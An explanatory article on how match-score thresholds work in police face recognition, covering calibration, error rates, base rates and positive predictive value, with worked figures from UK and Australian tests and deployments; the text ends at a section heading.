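# Confidence thresholds as safeguards in high-stakes recognition systems

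## What a match score is and how a threshold is set

A confidence threshold is the score below which a recognition or detection system discards a result. The system scores each comparison, for example by how alike two photographs of faces are. Providers commonly call this score "confidence" and write it as a percentage. They commonly respond to critics' warnings about false matches by saying that customers should set the threshold high. The best-documented cases come from police use of face recognition. Officers compare a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell with stored photographs of people police have previously arrested, and a wrong match can make someone with no connection to the offence a suspect.

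Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends that users of Rekognition, its image analysis service, set a threshold of 99% wherever highly accurate face matches are important. AWS also argued for this figure in a 2018 dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union, which Route Fifty covered in *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A police force that adopts this threshold could still misidentify people. AWS rightly cautions that even a similarity of 99% does not guarantee a match, and it has placed a moratorium on police use of the service's face comparison functions in criminal investigations, according to its *Rekognition face matching*.

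### From two photographs to one number

Face recognition software compares numerical summaries of photographs rather than the photographs themselves. The software first locates the face in an image, and a neural network then reduces the face to a list of numbers, called a feature vector or template. The software does the same for the second image and measures how close the two lists are. These steps are much the same across the industry, and *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation of 203 algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a clear diagram of them.

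Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce lists of numbers, called templates, that are close together even when light, pose and expression change, while pictures of different people produce templates that are far apart. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning. NIST found templates ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, and every developer keeps the contents secret.

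A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

s(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. For example, the lists (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1) each have length 3, and the products of their corresponding numbers add up to 8, so the score is 8/9, or 0.89. The first list scores 0 against a third list, (1, 2, −2). Real lists are much longer, but the score always falls between −1 and 1, the range that *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification* (2022) starts from. The score depends only on the angle between the two lists, and the calculation doesn't account for how many people look alike or whether the person in the photograph is in the database.

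Each provider chooses its own scale for match scores. AWS uses 0 to 100, while Digital Barriers, a British surveillance company, uses −1 to 1. Digital Barriers' *What is the match score and what should my threshold be* tells customers that the score is not a percentage and that scores in normal operation lie between −0.1 and 0.85. A customer who applied the advice "use 99%" to that product by setting the threshold to 0.99 would get practically no matches, true or false.

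### Why a score of 99% is not a 99% chance

If a system is calibrated, a user can read its scores as probabilities. *FairCal* (2021), a paper on fairness in face matching, gives the usual definition: among all pairs of photographs that the system scores at c, the share that show the same person is c, or P(same person | C = c) = c. For example, 99 of every 100 pairs that a calibrated system scores at 0.99 are true matches.

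Cosine similarity is not by itself the probability that two images show the same person. To convert it into one, a developer needs a separate collection of labelled pairs and must work out what share of the pairs at each score were true matches. In *FairCal*, a higher score always converts to a higher probability, so any threshold on the old scale has an exact counterpart on the new one. This kind of calibration makes the score easier to interpret but does not make the system better at telling people apart.

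Calibration also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all compared pairs that show the same person. If that share is half in the calibration set but one in many thousands in actual use, a stated 99% chance of a match will be much too high, even though the software is unchanged.

If the person sought is not in the database, the software will still find the closest face. That face may score well, but the chance that it belongs to the person is zero whatever the score. Identical twins cause a similar difficulty. One pair took part in the test behind *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation for the Home Office by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. Comparisons of one twin's photographs with the other's scored within the usual range for two photographs of the same person.

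The word "confidence" adds to the confusion because it refers to several different quantities. AWS describes its similarity threshold as a minimum "level of confidence" in the match, but according to AWS's *CompareFaces*, the "confidence" field in the same function's output concerns whether a box on the picture contains a face at all. Researchers use the word for other quantities. In *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification*, confidence grows with the distance between the score and the threshold, so moving the threshold changes the confidence even if the score stays the same. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) derives a confidence value between 0.5 and 1 from a model's right and wrong decisions on a particular set of test images. These are reasonable attempts to supply what the raw score lacks, but an officer who reads "99% confidence"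 on a screen cannot tell which quantity it is.

### Filtering a list, raising an alert, or returning the closest faces

A threshold's effect depends on how the deploying organisation uses the score. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, the probe image, and the system compares it with every picture in the reference database. The officer then sees a candidate list of only the faces that score above the threshold, in order of score, up to a maximum number. In live face recognition, cameras film a street and the software compares each passing face with a watchlist. A score above the threshold raises an alert, and an officer may stop the person.

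The remaining option is to have no threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of the closest faces, however low their scores. NIST treats this as standard for criminal investigations, where the threshold is zero, the investigator chooses the length of the list, and a human examiner always reviews it. In an invented example from NIST's report, a search returns Pat with a score of 3.142, Bob with 2.998, Ben with 1.602 and Zeke with 0.707. A threshold of 3 would leave only Pat on the list, while a threshold of zero keeps all four, who are all wrong if the person in the photograph isn't in the database.

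There is a decent case for searching without a threshold. NIST found thousands of searches in which the right face ranked first but with a low score, and a strict threshold would have discarded those leads. In at least 5% of images, scores were too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. The drawback is that every search for a person who is not in the database returns false candidates, and only the human reviewer can keep them from leading to an investigation. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) links false arrests to this situation, where the top-ranked person is not the person in the probe image. A provider's advice about a 99% threshold is irrelevant to a police force that searches this way, because it uses no threshold.

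### The error rates

Testers distinguish mated searches, in which the person sought is in the reference database, from non-mated searches, in which the person is not. The two kinds produce different errors, so testers measure a separate error rate for each.

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone above the threshold. If a system always returns a fixed number of faces, its FPIR is always 100%. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, describes FPIR as not meaningful in that case.

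Some providers instead quote a false match rate (FMR), the share of single comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Searching a database of 180,000 images involves about 180,000 comparisons, so an FMR of one in a million can be expected to produce false matches in far more than one search in a million.

Neither TPIR nor FPIR depends on how many searches are mated, so they are good for comparing systems but cannot by themselves give the positive predictive value, the share of returned matches that are correct. In casework, an officer does not know beforehand whether a search is mated.

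### Choosing a threshold from two sets of scores

To choose a threshold, a tester runs many searches of both kinds and collects two sets of scores. From each mated search comes the score of the right face. From each non-mated search comes the highest score that any wrong face achieved. For a threshold T, and leaving aside the rare mated search in which the right face ranks too low to make the list, the two rates are simple counts:

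TPIR(T) = share of the mated scores above T

FPIR(T) = share of the top non-mated scores above T

Raising the threshold T can lower the true match and false match rates but never raise them. If the lowest mated score (from two images of the same person) is above the highest non-mated score (from images of different people), any threshold between them produces no errors on the test data. Usually the two sets of scores overlap. NIST attributes the overlap to poor photographs and ageing, which lower mated scores, and to twins and lookalikes, whose non-mated scores are high. The threshold cannot remove this overlap, only change the balance between missed matches and false matches.

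One way to set a threshold is to choose a tolerable false positive identification rate (FPIR), say one in a thousand searches for people who are not in the database. The threshold is then the score that only that share of those searches exceeds, and the organisation accepts whatever true positive identification rate (TPIR) results. When NIST did this with algorithms from 2018 and a database of 12 million people, the most accurate algorithm in its comparison missed 7.9% of searches for people who were in the database. Algorithms have improved since, but the method is the same. An organisation can also start from the number of results its staff have time to review. ISO/IEC discourage single summary figures such as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, because hardly anyone wants to run a system at that threshold. Any overall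 figure should reflect the consequences of each kind of error in the particular use, which are for the deploying organisation to judge.

According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), thresholds fixed before deployment are unreliable because scores shift so much with image quality and with the size and make-up of the database. The paper tests an alternative that needs no threshold and relies on agreement about the top-ranked identity. Across 36 combinations of database and image quality, this method performed as well on degraded images as a threshold that the researchers had re-tuned for each combination, which no police force could do in practice. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* uses a related method based on where the other photographs of the top-ranked person fall in the ranking, which requires several photographs of each person in the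 database. Both methods are at the research stage, and police systems still rely on thresholds and human review.

### A worked example: the Cognitec test

The National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police make about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million images, and treat the results as intelligence, not evidence. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec has since moved to version 5.9, which the company describes as more accurate and less biased.

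The test used 401 volunteers from acting and extras agencies and the Police Cadets. They had posed in 2022 for custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures, ordinary digital photographs and selfies. The laboratory placed one portrait of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs of some 116,000 people. It then ran 3,513 mated searches with the volunteers' other pictures. It also ran 3,914 non-mated searches with those same pictures plus the 401 portraits, each time excluding the volunteer's own portrait from the possible matches.

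Under the standard, this was a technology evaluation, in which an algorithm was run on stored images without officers. Conditions were favourable, since the faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the testers marked the eyes by hand in 28 pictures that had given odd results. They also left comparisons between the two twins out of the non-mated figures.

With no threshold the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. Two of the others had the right person second, and in the last the software could not process the picture. A provider could advertise that as 99.9% accuracy. But without a threshold every one of the 3,914 non-mated searches would also have returned a face, and every face would have been wrong. The picture changes as the threshold rises:

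| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Mated searches without the right person (of 3,513) | Non-mated searches with a false match (of 3,914) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | about 285 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | about 91 | about 8 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | about 35 | about 106 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | about 18 | about 513 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | about 7 | about 1,276 |

These counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages, but they are the easiest way to see the effect of each step. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 recovers about 190 true matches and adds 8 false ones, which many investigators would accept. Lowering it to 0.80 recovers about 55 more true matches but adds nearly 100 false ones. Going from 0.75 to 0.70 recovers about ten true matches and adds more than 750 false ones. These ratios hold for the test's mix of searches, split almost evenly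 between people with and without a custody photograph. A police force whose searches mostly concern people without one would get more false matches for each true match recovered at every step.

The figures are also averages across all the volunteers, and the laboratory found that at some settings the errors were distributed very unevenly by ethnicity, sex and age.

The Home Office says that over 99% of mated searches succeed at the police's operational setting. In the laboratory's table, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, so the zero at 0.90 seems to describe a stricter setting than the one police were using.

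### What zero errors prove

At a threshold of 0.90, the test produced no false positives in 3,914 non-mated searches. The true false positive rate could still be above zero, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how far above.

If the true error rate is p and the searches are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n searches is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In ISO/IEC's example, 300 independent trials without an error support a claim of 1% or less with 95% confidence. With 3,914 searches, the upper bound is 3/3,914, or about 0.08%.

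The weak point is the assumption that the searches are independent. They came from only 401 people, each of whom appears about ten times. A volunteer who resembles someone in the 180,000 photographs will tend to match that person repeatedly, while most volunteers never match anyone. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which tested a live system on video of the same volunteers, shows this clustering. At a threshold of 45 on that system's scale, 27 people triggered 48 false alerts. At 50, ten people triggered 21, and at 55, three people triggered seven.

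The Cognitec results show the same pattern. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory reports an FPIR of 2.7% with a standard error (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty) of 0.5 percentage points. If the searches were fully independent, the standard error would be about 0.26 points. This suggests that the 3,914 searches provided roughly as much information as 1,050 independent ones. If the clustering is similar at 0.90, the upper bound on FPIR at that threshold is closer to 0.3%.

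A more cautious estimate treats the 401 volunteers, rather than their searches, as the sample. None of them had a false match in about ten searches each. By the rule of three, at most about 0.75% of people like them would have one (3/401), and the rate per search cannot be higher than that share. ISO/IEC see little merit in discarding repeated attempts, because they add information, but warn that substituting the number of attempts for the number of people in the uncertainty formula is generally invalid. The bound therefore lies between 0.08% and 0.75%, and anyone responsible for the consequences should plan for the upper end. In 25,000 non-mated searches of a database the size of the test's, 0.08% would mean 20 searches with a false match and 0.75% would mean nearly 190.

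Even the larger figure accounts only for chance variation between samples of similar people and similar photographs, not for blurred video or a larger database.

### The same number on another system's scale

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and the same numbers of searches. The right faces scored between 3981 and 18,922, and the best wrong faces scored between 1077 and 3051. The ranges do not overlap, so any threshold from 3052 to 3981 gives a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0%. The table compares some of Idemia's settings with Cognitec's and Corsight's, all against about 180,000 reference images.

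| System | Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Images searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | photographs |
| Cognitec | 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | photographs |
| Idemia | 2010 | 100.0% | 5.0% | photographs |
| Idemia | 3500 | 100.0% | 0.0% | photographs |
| Idemia | 7727 | 95.0% | 0.0% | photographs |
| Corsight | 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | street video |

The threshold of 3500 in the Idemia test was only about 18% of the highest score, which sounds too low, but it separated every true match from every false one. Cognitec's threshold of 0.80 sounds far stricter, but it produced a false match in one out of 37 non-mated searches.

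The effect of raising the threshold also differs between algorithms. Adding 3.5 points to Corsight's threshold roughly halves the false positive identification rate (FPIR), whereas raising Cognitec's from 0.80 to 0.85 cuts it more than tenfold. The National Physical Laboratory notes that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

Idemia's clean result should be treated with the same caution as Cognitec's zero. The laboratory found the gap between 3052 and 3981 by looking at the scores, then reported how well a threshold inside that gap performs on the same scores. More searches could narrow the gap, by adding a lower true score or a higher false one, but could not widen it. The sample is again 401 people, in mostly good photographs. Even so, the result is much better than Cognitec's on the same material and is a good reason to prefer the newer algorithm.

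The change of supplier would make a force's written policy of "disregard matches below 0.8" meaningless. A software upgrade might do the same, since a new version may score the same faces differently. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the recommended settings for the new service will be based on the laboratory's results and other evidence. A usable rule includes the algorithm and version, the TPIR and FPIR that testers measured at the chosen setting, and the number of people and kind of images used in the test.

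## Working out how many alerts are correct

An officer looking at a returned match needs to know its positive predictive value, which is the probability that the match is correct. This depends on TPIR, FPIR and the base rate, which for a database search is the share of searches that are mated, meaning the person searched for is in the database.

### Counting searches

Take the Cognitec results at a threshold of 0.80, where TPIR was 99% and FPIR 2.7%, and suppose that a police force runs 10,000 searches. If half of them are mated, the system returns the right person in 4,950 of those 5,000 and a wrong person in 135 of the other 5,000. About 97% of the matches are then correct. The share falls quickly as mated searches become rarer:

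| Mated searches (of 10,000) | Right person returned | Wrong person returned | Matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 135 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 243 | 80% |
| 100 | 99 | 267 | 27% |

The software and the threshold are the same in every row. The number of wrong matches only doubles from top to bottom, but the number of right ones falls fifty-fold because there are fewer people for the system to find. Writing b for the base rate, the same calculation as a formula is:

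PPV = (TPIR × b) / (TPIR × b + FPIR × (1 − b))

The denominator adds the correct matches to the wrong ones, and the two terms are equal when b is about 2.7%. So at this setting, most matches are wrong if fewer than about one search in 38 is mated.

The formula assumes that a mated search returns either the right person or nobody, but the list may also contain a wrong face that scored above the threshold. If that happens in 2.7% of mated searches too, the share of correct matches in the top row drops from 97% to 95%, while the bottom row hardly changes. A single search can also return several wrong faces, which count as one false positive in FPIR. Selectivity is the average number of faces that a non-mated search returns. It is close to FPIR at strict thresholds but well above it at lenient ones.

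### Estimating the base rate

Few organisations know their base rate. If a search returns no candidates, the person may be absent from the database or the system may have missed them. Investigators may also drop a candidate without establishing who was in the picture. The base rate probably also varies with the offence, since a prolific shoplifter is more likely to have a custody photograph than a first-time offender.

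A force could look at cases it solved by other means and count how many of the offenders had a photograph in the database on the day of the search. This would tend to overstate the base rate, because people with a police record are easier to identify from fingerprints or an officer's memory.

Another estimate starts from r, the share of all searches that return anyone. Rearranging the terms above gives:

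b = (r − FPIR) / (TPIR − FPIR)

If 12% of searches return someone, the base rate b is just under 10%. The method is unreliable when r is close to FPIR, because a small error in FPIR then has a large effect on the result. If 3.7% of searches return someone and FPIR is 2.7%, b is 1.0% and 28% of matches are correct. If the true FPIR is 3.2%, one standard error higher in the Cognitec test, b is 0.5% and only 14% of matches are correct.

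The most dependable approach is for the force to draw a random sample of returned matches, including those that investigators abandoned, and use independent evidence to check whether each one was right. This takes staff time, but it measures the positive predictive value on the force's own photographs without needing the base rate.

### Why one recommended threshold cannot suit every customer

The Cognitec figures give very different results for three customers who buy the same software but have different base rates:

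| Threshold | Correct if half of searches are mated | Correct if one in ten is mated | Correct if one in a hundred is mated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 88% | 46% | 7% |
| 0.80 | 97% | 80% | 27% |
| 0.85 | over 99% | 98% | about 83% |

A customer that wants at least 95% of matches to be correct can use a threshold of 0.80 if half of its searches are mated, but needs about 0.85 if one in ten is. If only one in a hundred is mated, even 0.85 is too low. The test produced no false positives at 0.90, but that result doesn't guarantee 95% at this base rate. The guaranteed share of correct matches is 92% if the upper bound on FPIR is 0.08%, and 55% if it is 0.75%, the two bounds worked out earlier.

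The provider also cannot recommend the strictest setting to everyone. If half of a force's searches are mated, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would avoid about 135 wrong matches in 10,000 searches but lose about 355 correct ones. That might be a good trade if a match leads straight to an arrest, and a poor one if it leads to an hour of checking. The provider doesn't know the base rate or what the customer does with a match, so the most it can responsibly supply is the table of error rates that a customer needs to work out its own threshold.

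### Looking for a few people in a crowd

Live face recognition has a much lower base rate than most database searches because almost nobody who walks past the camera is on the watchlist. In South Wales Police's first 15 events, 2,451 of the 2,685 alerts (91%) were wrong, according to The Verge Today's *South Wales police automated facial recognition false positives privacy security*. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports that the number of wrong alerts has since fallen steeply. Better software is a large part of the reason.

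*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) is the main British test of the newer software. It evaluated NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, for the National Physical Laboratory. Police forces' own records of live recognition show the alerts but not the wanted people who walked past unnoticed, so Mansfield's team sent 405 volunteers into the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk to record who had passed and when. The team then replayed the video against a watchlist that included the volunteers' photographs, to count missed matches, and against about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, to count false matches. Each count covered about 4,000 passes.

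Operational watchlists are much shorter, so Mansfield scaled the false positive rate down to a list of 10,000. The last column below adds the share of alerts that would be correct (the positive predictive value) if one passer-by in 1,000 were on the list.

| NeoFace threshold | TPIR | FPIR, 178,000 images | Expected FPIR, 10,000 images | Correct alerts if one in 1,000 is listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
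| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 59% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 77% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 86% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | at least 95% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | under 0.004% | at least 95% |

NeoFace's default threshold is 0.60, and Mansfield recommended going no lower where operations allow. The lowest threshold that produced no false positives in the test was 0.64, which the Metropolitan Police now uses in London. At that setting, about one in five people on the watchlist walks past without an alert.

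### What the police figures show

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using live facial recognition in March 2026. London has by far the fullest record. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October, all at a threshold of 0.64 and most with a watchlist of about 17,000 to 18,700 entries. The rows add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 false alerts. For the force's previous reporting year, 2024–25, POST gives 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, at a threshold of 0.6.

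The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* describes a trial that ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces at 43 locations and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force calls its threshold "conservative" but does not publish the number. It appears to have used NEC's software. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* notes an NEC logo in the force's video and a privacy assessment for the company's product.

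Smaller British operations provide less evidence. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* covers Essex Police's 38 deployments up to February 2025, and its *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* covers three months of alerts in Sussex. The campaign group Big Brother Watch publicised the British Transport Police's pilot at London stations in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

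| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January–October 2026 | about 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, 2023–25 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
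| Sussex, three months | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

Sussex Police had no errors in 61 alerts and called its system "100 percent" accurate. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to about 5% of alerts being wrong. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 55 alerts, none recorded as false, from about 116,000 faces across six deployments between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) reports two alerts, both correct, from about 7,500 faces at the port of Holyhead, at a threshold of 0.64. These results are encouraging, but with so few alerts they would look much the same if one alert in 50 were wrong.

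Mansfield's test could establish only that, with a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 10,000, there should be fewer than one false alert in 25,000 passes. Police use in London has since involved over a thousand times as many passes, and the force recorded one false alert in about 270,000 faces with a longer watchlist. That record is large enough to be persuasive, and it is the best available evidence that a threshold chosen from a proper test can keep false alerts few when the watchlist is of modest size.

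The record lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed and leaves about a dozen more unclassified. Even if all of these were wrong, fewer than 3% of alerts would be false. The police decide for themselves which alerts were true, but they usually do so by speaking to the person on the spot, which is a far quicker and better check than most retrospective searches get.

The record also gives a rough base rate. If NeoFace catches 79% of listed people, as it did with the volunteers, then about 2,860 true alerts imply that about 3,600 listed people passed the cameras, or one face in 1,300, and that the system missed about 760 of them. The real number of misses is probably higher, because the volunteers' reference photographs were taken on the same day as the video, while many custody photographs are years old.

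A true alert means only that the system recognised the right person. The 2,067 true alerts in London in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests. The accuracy of the alerts does not show whether officers had good reason to stop the people they did not arrest.

### The dispute over denominators

Western Australia's police gave their error rate as 0.00065%, which is nine false alerts divided by all 1.38 million faces. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Dividing the nine false alerts by all 292 alerts gives 3.1%, which is nearly 5,000 times as high.

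Both calculations are right. The first gives a shopper in Perth the risk of a false alert on walking past the camera, which is one in 153,000. An officer who has just received an alert needs the second, as does the person the officer is about to approach. It gives the share of alerts that were wrong, about one in 32, which is 100% minus the positive predictive value.

Supporters prefer the rate of false alerts per face scanned because it is very low. Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* quotes Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, citing more than three million faces and "just 12 false alerts" in a year. This fairly describes how rarely passers-by are wrongly flagged. But the rate is tiny for any system that seldom raises an alert, including one that never finds anybody, so it cannot distinguish a useful deployment from a useless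 one. The British Transport Police had a single false alert in 330,000 faces, a rate of 0.0003%. The Metropolitan Police reported the same rate for 2024–25, yet the British Transport Police's station cameras had not found one person on the watchlist. One alert is too few to estimate how often that system errs.

Critics prefer the rate per alert because it concerns the people police approach, but it depends heavily on where the cameras are. In 2026, an alert in Western Australia was about five times as likely to be wrong as one in London. Part of that gap came from a difference in false alerts per face, which was less than twofold. The rest came from the base rate, since London's cameras raised one alert for every 1,600 faces and Western Australia's one for every 4,700. The alert rate also varied within the Australian trial, from one in about 15,000 faces at the Perth Royal Show to one in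 about 4,200 elsewhere. A force could improve its rate per alert by moving its cameras to a street where more wanted people pass, without making the system less likely to flag an innocent passer-by.

Forces should therefore publish the number of faces scanned, alerts and false alerts for each deployment, along with the threshold, as London does, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. How officers treat people who are wrongly flagged also matters. In London in 2024–25, officers spoke briefly to six of the ten people wrongly flagged and did not stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. In Western Australia, all nine false alerts led to an interaction with police. Neither force arrested anyone because of a false alert.

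### Corsight, and the pause in Essex

London's figures are for NeoFace at 0.64 and do not apply to other software. The National Physical Laboratory replayed the 2022 video through Corsight's Apollo 4 and published the results in March 2026. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, TPIR was 89%. The laboratory expects one false alert in about 5,700 passes at that threshold with a watchlist of 18,000, and one in 57,000 with a list of 1,800.

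If one passer-by in 1,000 is on the longer list, about 84% of alerts would be correct. The shorter list would produce a tenth as many false alerts, which would benefit the public, but each alert would not necessarily be more trustworthy. If the people on the shorter list are no more likely to walk past than those on the longer one, correct alerts would also fall tenfold, and about 84% of alerts would still be correct.

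The College of Policing, which sets professional guidance for officers in England and Wales, suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passes in most operations. This standard is weak, because in a crowd where one person in 1,000 is on the watchlist, a system that only just met it would produce more wrong alerts than right ones. The Metropolitan Police's recorded false alert rate is about 270 times lower than the College's limit.

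The laboratory used the College's figure to judge whether Corsight treats demographic groups fairly. It considered the algorithm equitable at thresholds of 55 and above. It did not consider it equitable at 50 with a list of 18,000, because the expected rate for Black women was about one in 375 passes, compared with one in 1,900 for the volunteers as a whole.

Essex Police, which had used Corsight's software, paused its live deployments after identifying "potential accuracy and bias risks", according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a statement by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The statement does not specify which setting or result prompted the decision. The pause is compatible with a record of one false alert in 61, because a single error cannot show how errors are distributed.

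London also has few false alerts from which to judge fairness. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten in 2024–25 were of Black people, and that the force called this a very small sample and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the share of passers-by who were Black. If that share was 40% and the alerts were independent, eight or more of the ten would be of Black people by chance about 1% of the time; if it was half, about 5%. The fewer false alerts a system produces, the harder it is to judge its fairness from its operational record, and a force that wants to measure fairness has to test with volunteers at a lower threshold or against a much larger watchlist.

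## Allowing for the size of the database searched

London's cameras compare each face with a watchlist of about 18,000 entries. A detective who searches the Police National Database compares one photograph with about 19 million images, a thousand times as many. Every comparison is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold, so a threshold that works well on a watchlist can be useless on a national database.

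### From one comparison to a whole search

A non-mated search returns nobody only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold. A single comparison does so with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N do so with probability (1 − FMR)ᴺ, and in every other case the search returns at least one wrong face:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula and an approximation, FPIR ≈ N × FMR, which is accurate when N × FMR is well below one. Mansfield scaled the NeoFace results from 178,000 images to a watchlist of 10,000 in the same proportion.

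An FMR of one in a million sounds safe, but its effect depends on N:

| Images in the database | Wrong faces expected per non-mated search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 850,000 | 0.85 | 57% |
| 19 million | 19 | practically 100% |

To hold the false positive identification rate at 1% when searching 19 million images, a system needs a false match rate of about 5 in 10 billion, nearly 2,000 times lower than one in a million. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate takes almost six billion comparisons without an error, and the Cognitec test included about 700 million.

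A provider can truthfully quote the same one-to-one accuracy to a customer with a thousand images and a customer with millions. In *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2022) studied simulated databases of up to 100,000 people and real mugshots of about 13,000. The equal error rate, which comes from single comparisons, stayed stable as the database grew, but the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase.

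The formula also gives an idea of what the Cognitec results, measured on about 180,000 images, would become on a database 105 times larger:

| Threshold | FPIR measured on 180,000 images | FPIR predicted for 19 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | about 19% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% (upper bound 0.08% to 0.75%) | upper bound 8% to 55% |

The top row matters most, because police appear to search at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If the prediction is right, almost every search at that threshold for someone without a custody photograph returns at least one wrong face. Even the absence of false matches at 0.90 is compatible with a false match in one in 12 non-mated searches, or in more than half of them under the more cautious bound.

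### When the formula fails

These predictions are probably too high, because comparisons that share a probe image are not independent. Friedman and colleagues describe an earlier theoretical study that assumed independence and fitted real data badly. The earlier researchers attributed the poor fit to image quality, which affects all of a probe's scores together, and got a much better fit after sorting the images by quality.

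The effect can be large. Suppose, for example, that nine probe images in ten never produce a false match and the tenth does so in one comparison out of 100,000. The average FMR is still one in a million, but on 850,000 images only about 10% of non-mated searches return a wrong face, rather than 57%, and those that do return eight or nine on average. The expected number of wrong faces is unchanged, but they are concentrated on a few probes, much as the Cognitec false matches seem to be. The national database also holds several photographs of many people, and a second picture of the same person adds less risk than a picture of someone new. The 94% is therefore best read as an upper estimate, assuming the larger database has a similar mix of people and pictures.

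The formula can also fail because of how the software searches. NIST notes that most algorithms compare the probe with each image in turn and sort the scores, but that "a significant minority" do not. Some adjust the highest non-mated scores so that FPIR stays constant however large the database is. An adjustment that lowers strangers' scores in a large database may also suppress some correct matches, so a buyer should ask for TPIR at the same database size. Calculations from single comparisons don't work for these algorithms, and NIST says that testers have to run actual one-to-many searches.

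An organisation deploying such a system can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing on its own database. It can run searches with photographs of people known not to be in the database, such as consenting volunteers, and count how often the search returns anyone.

### Closer lookalikes, and people of the same group

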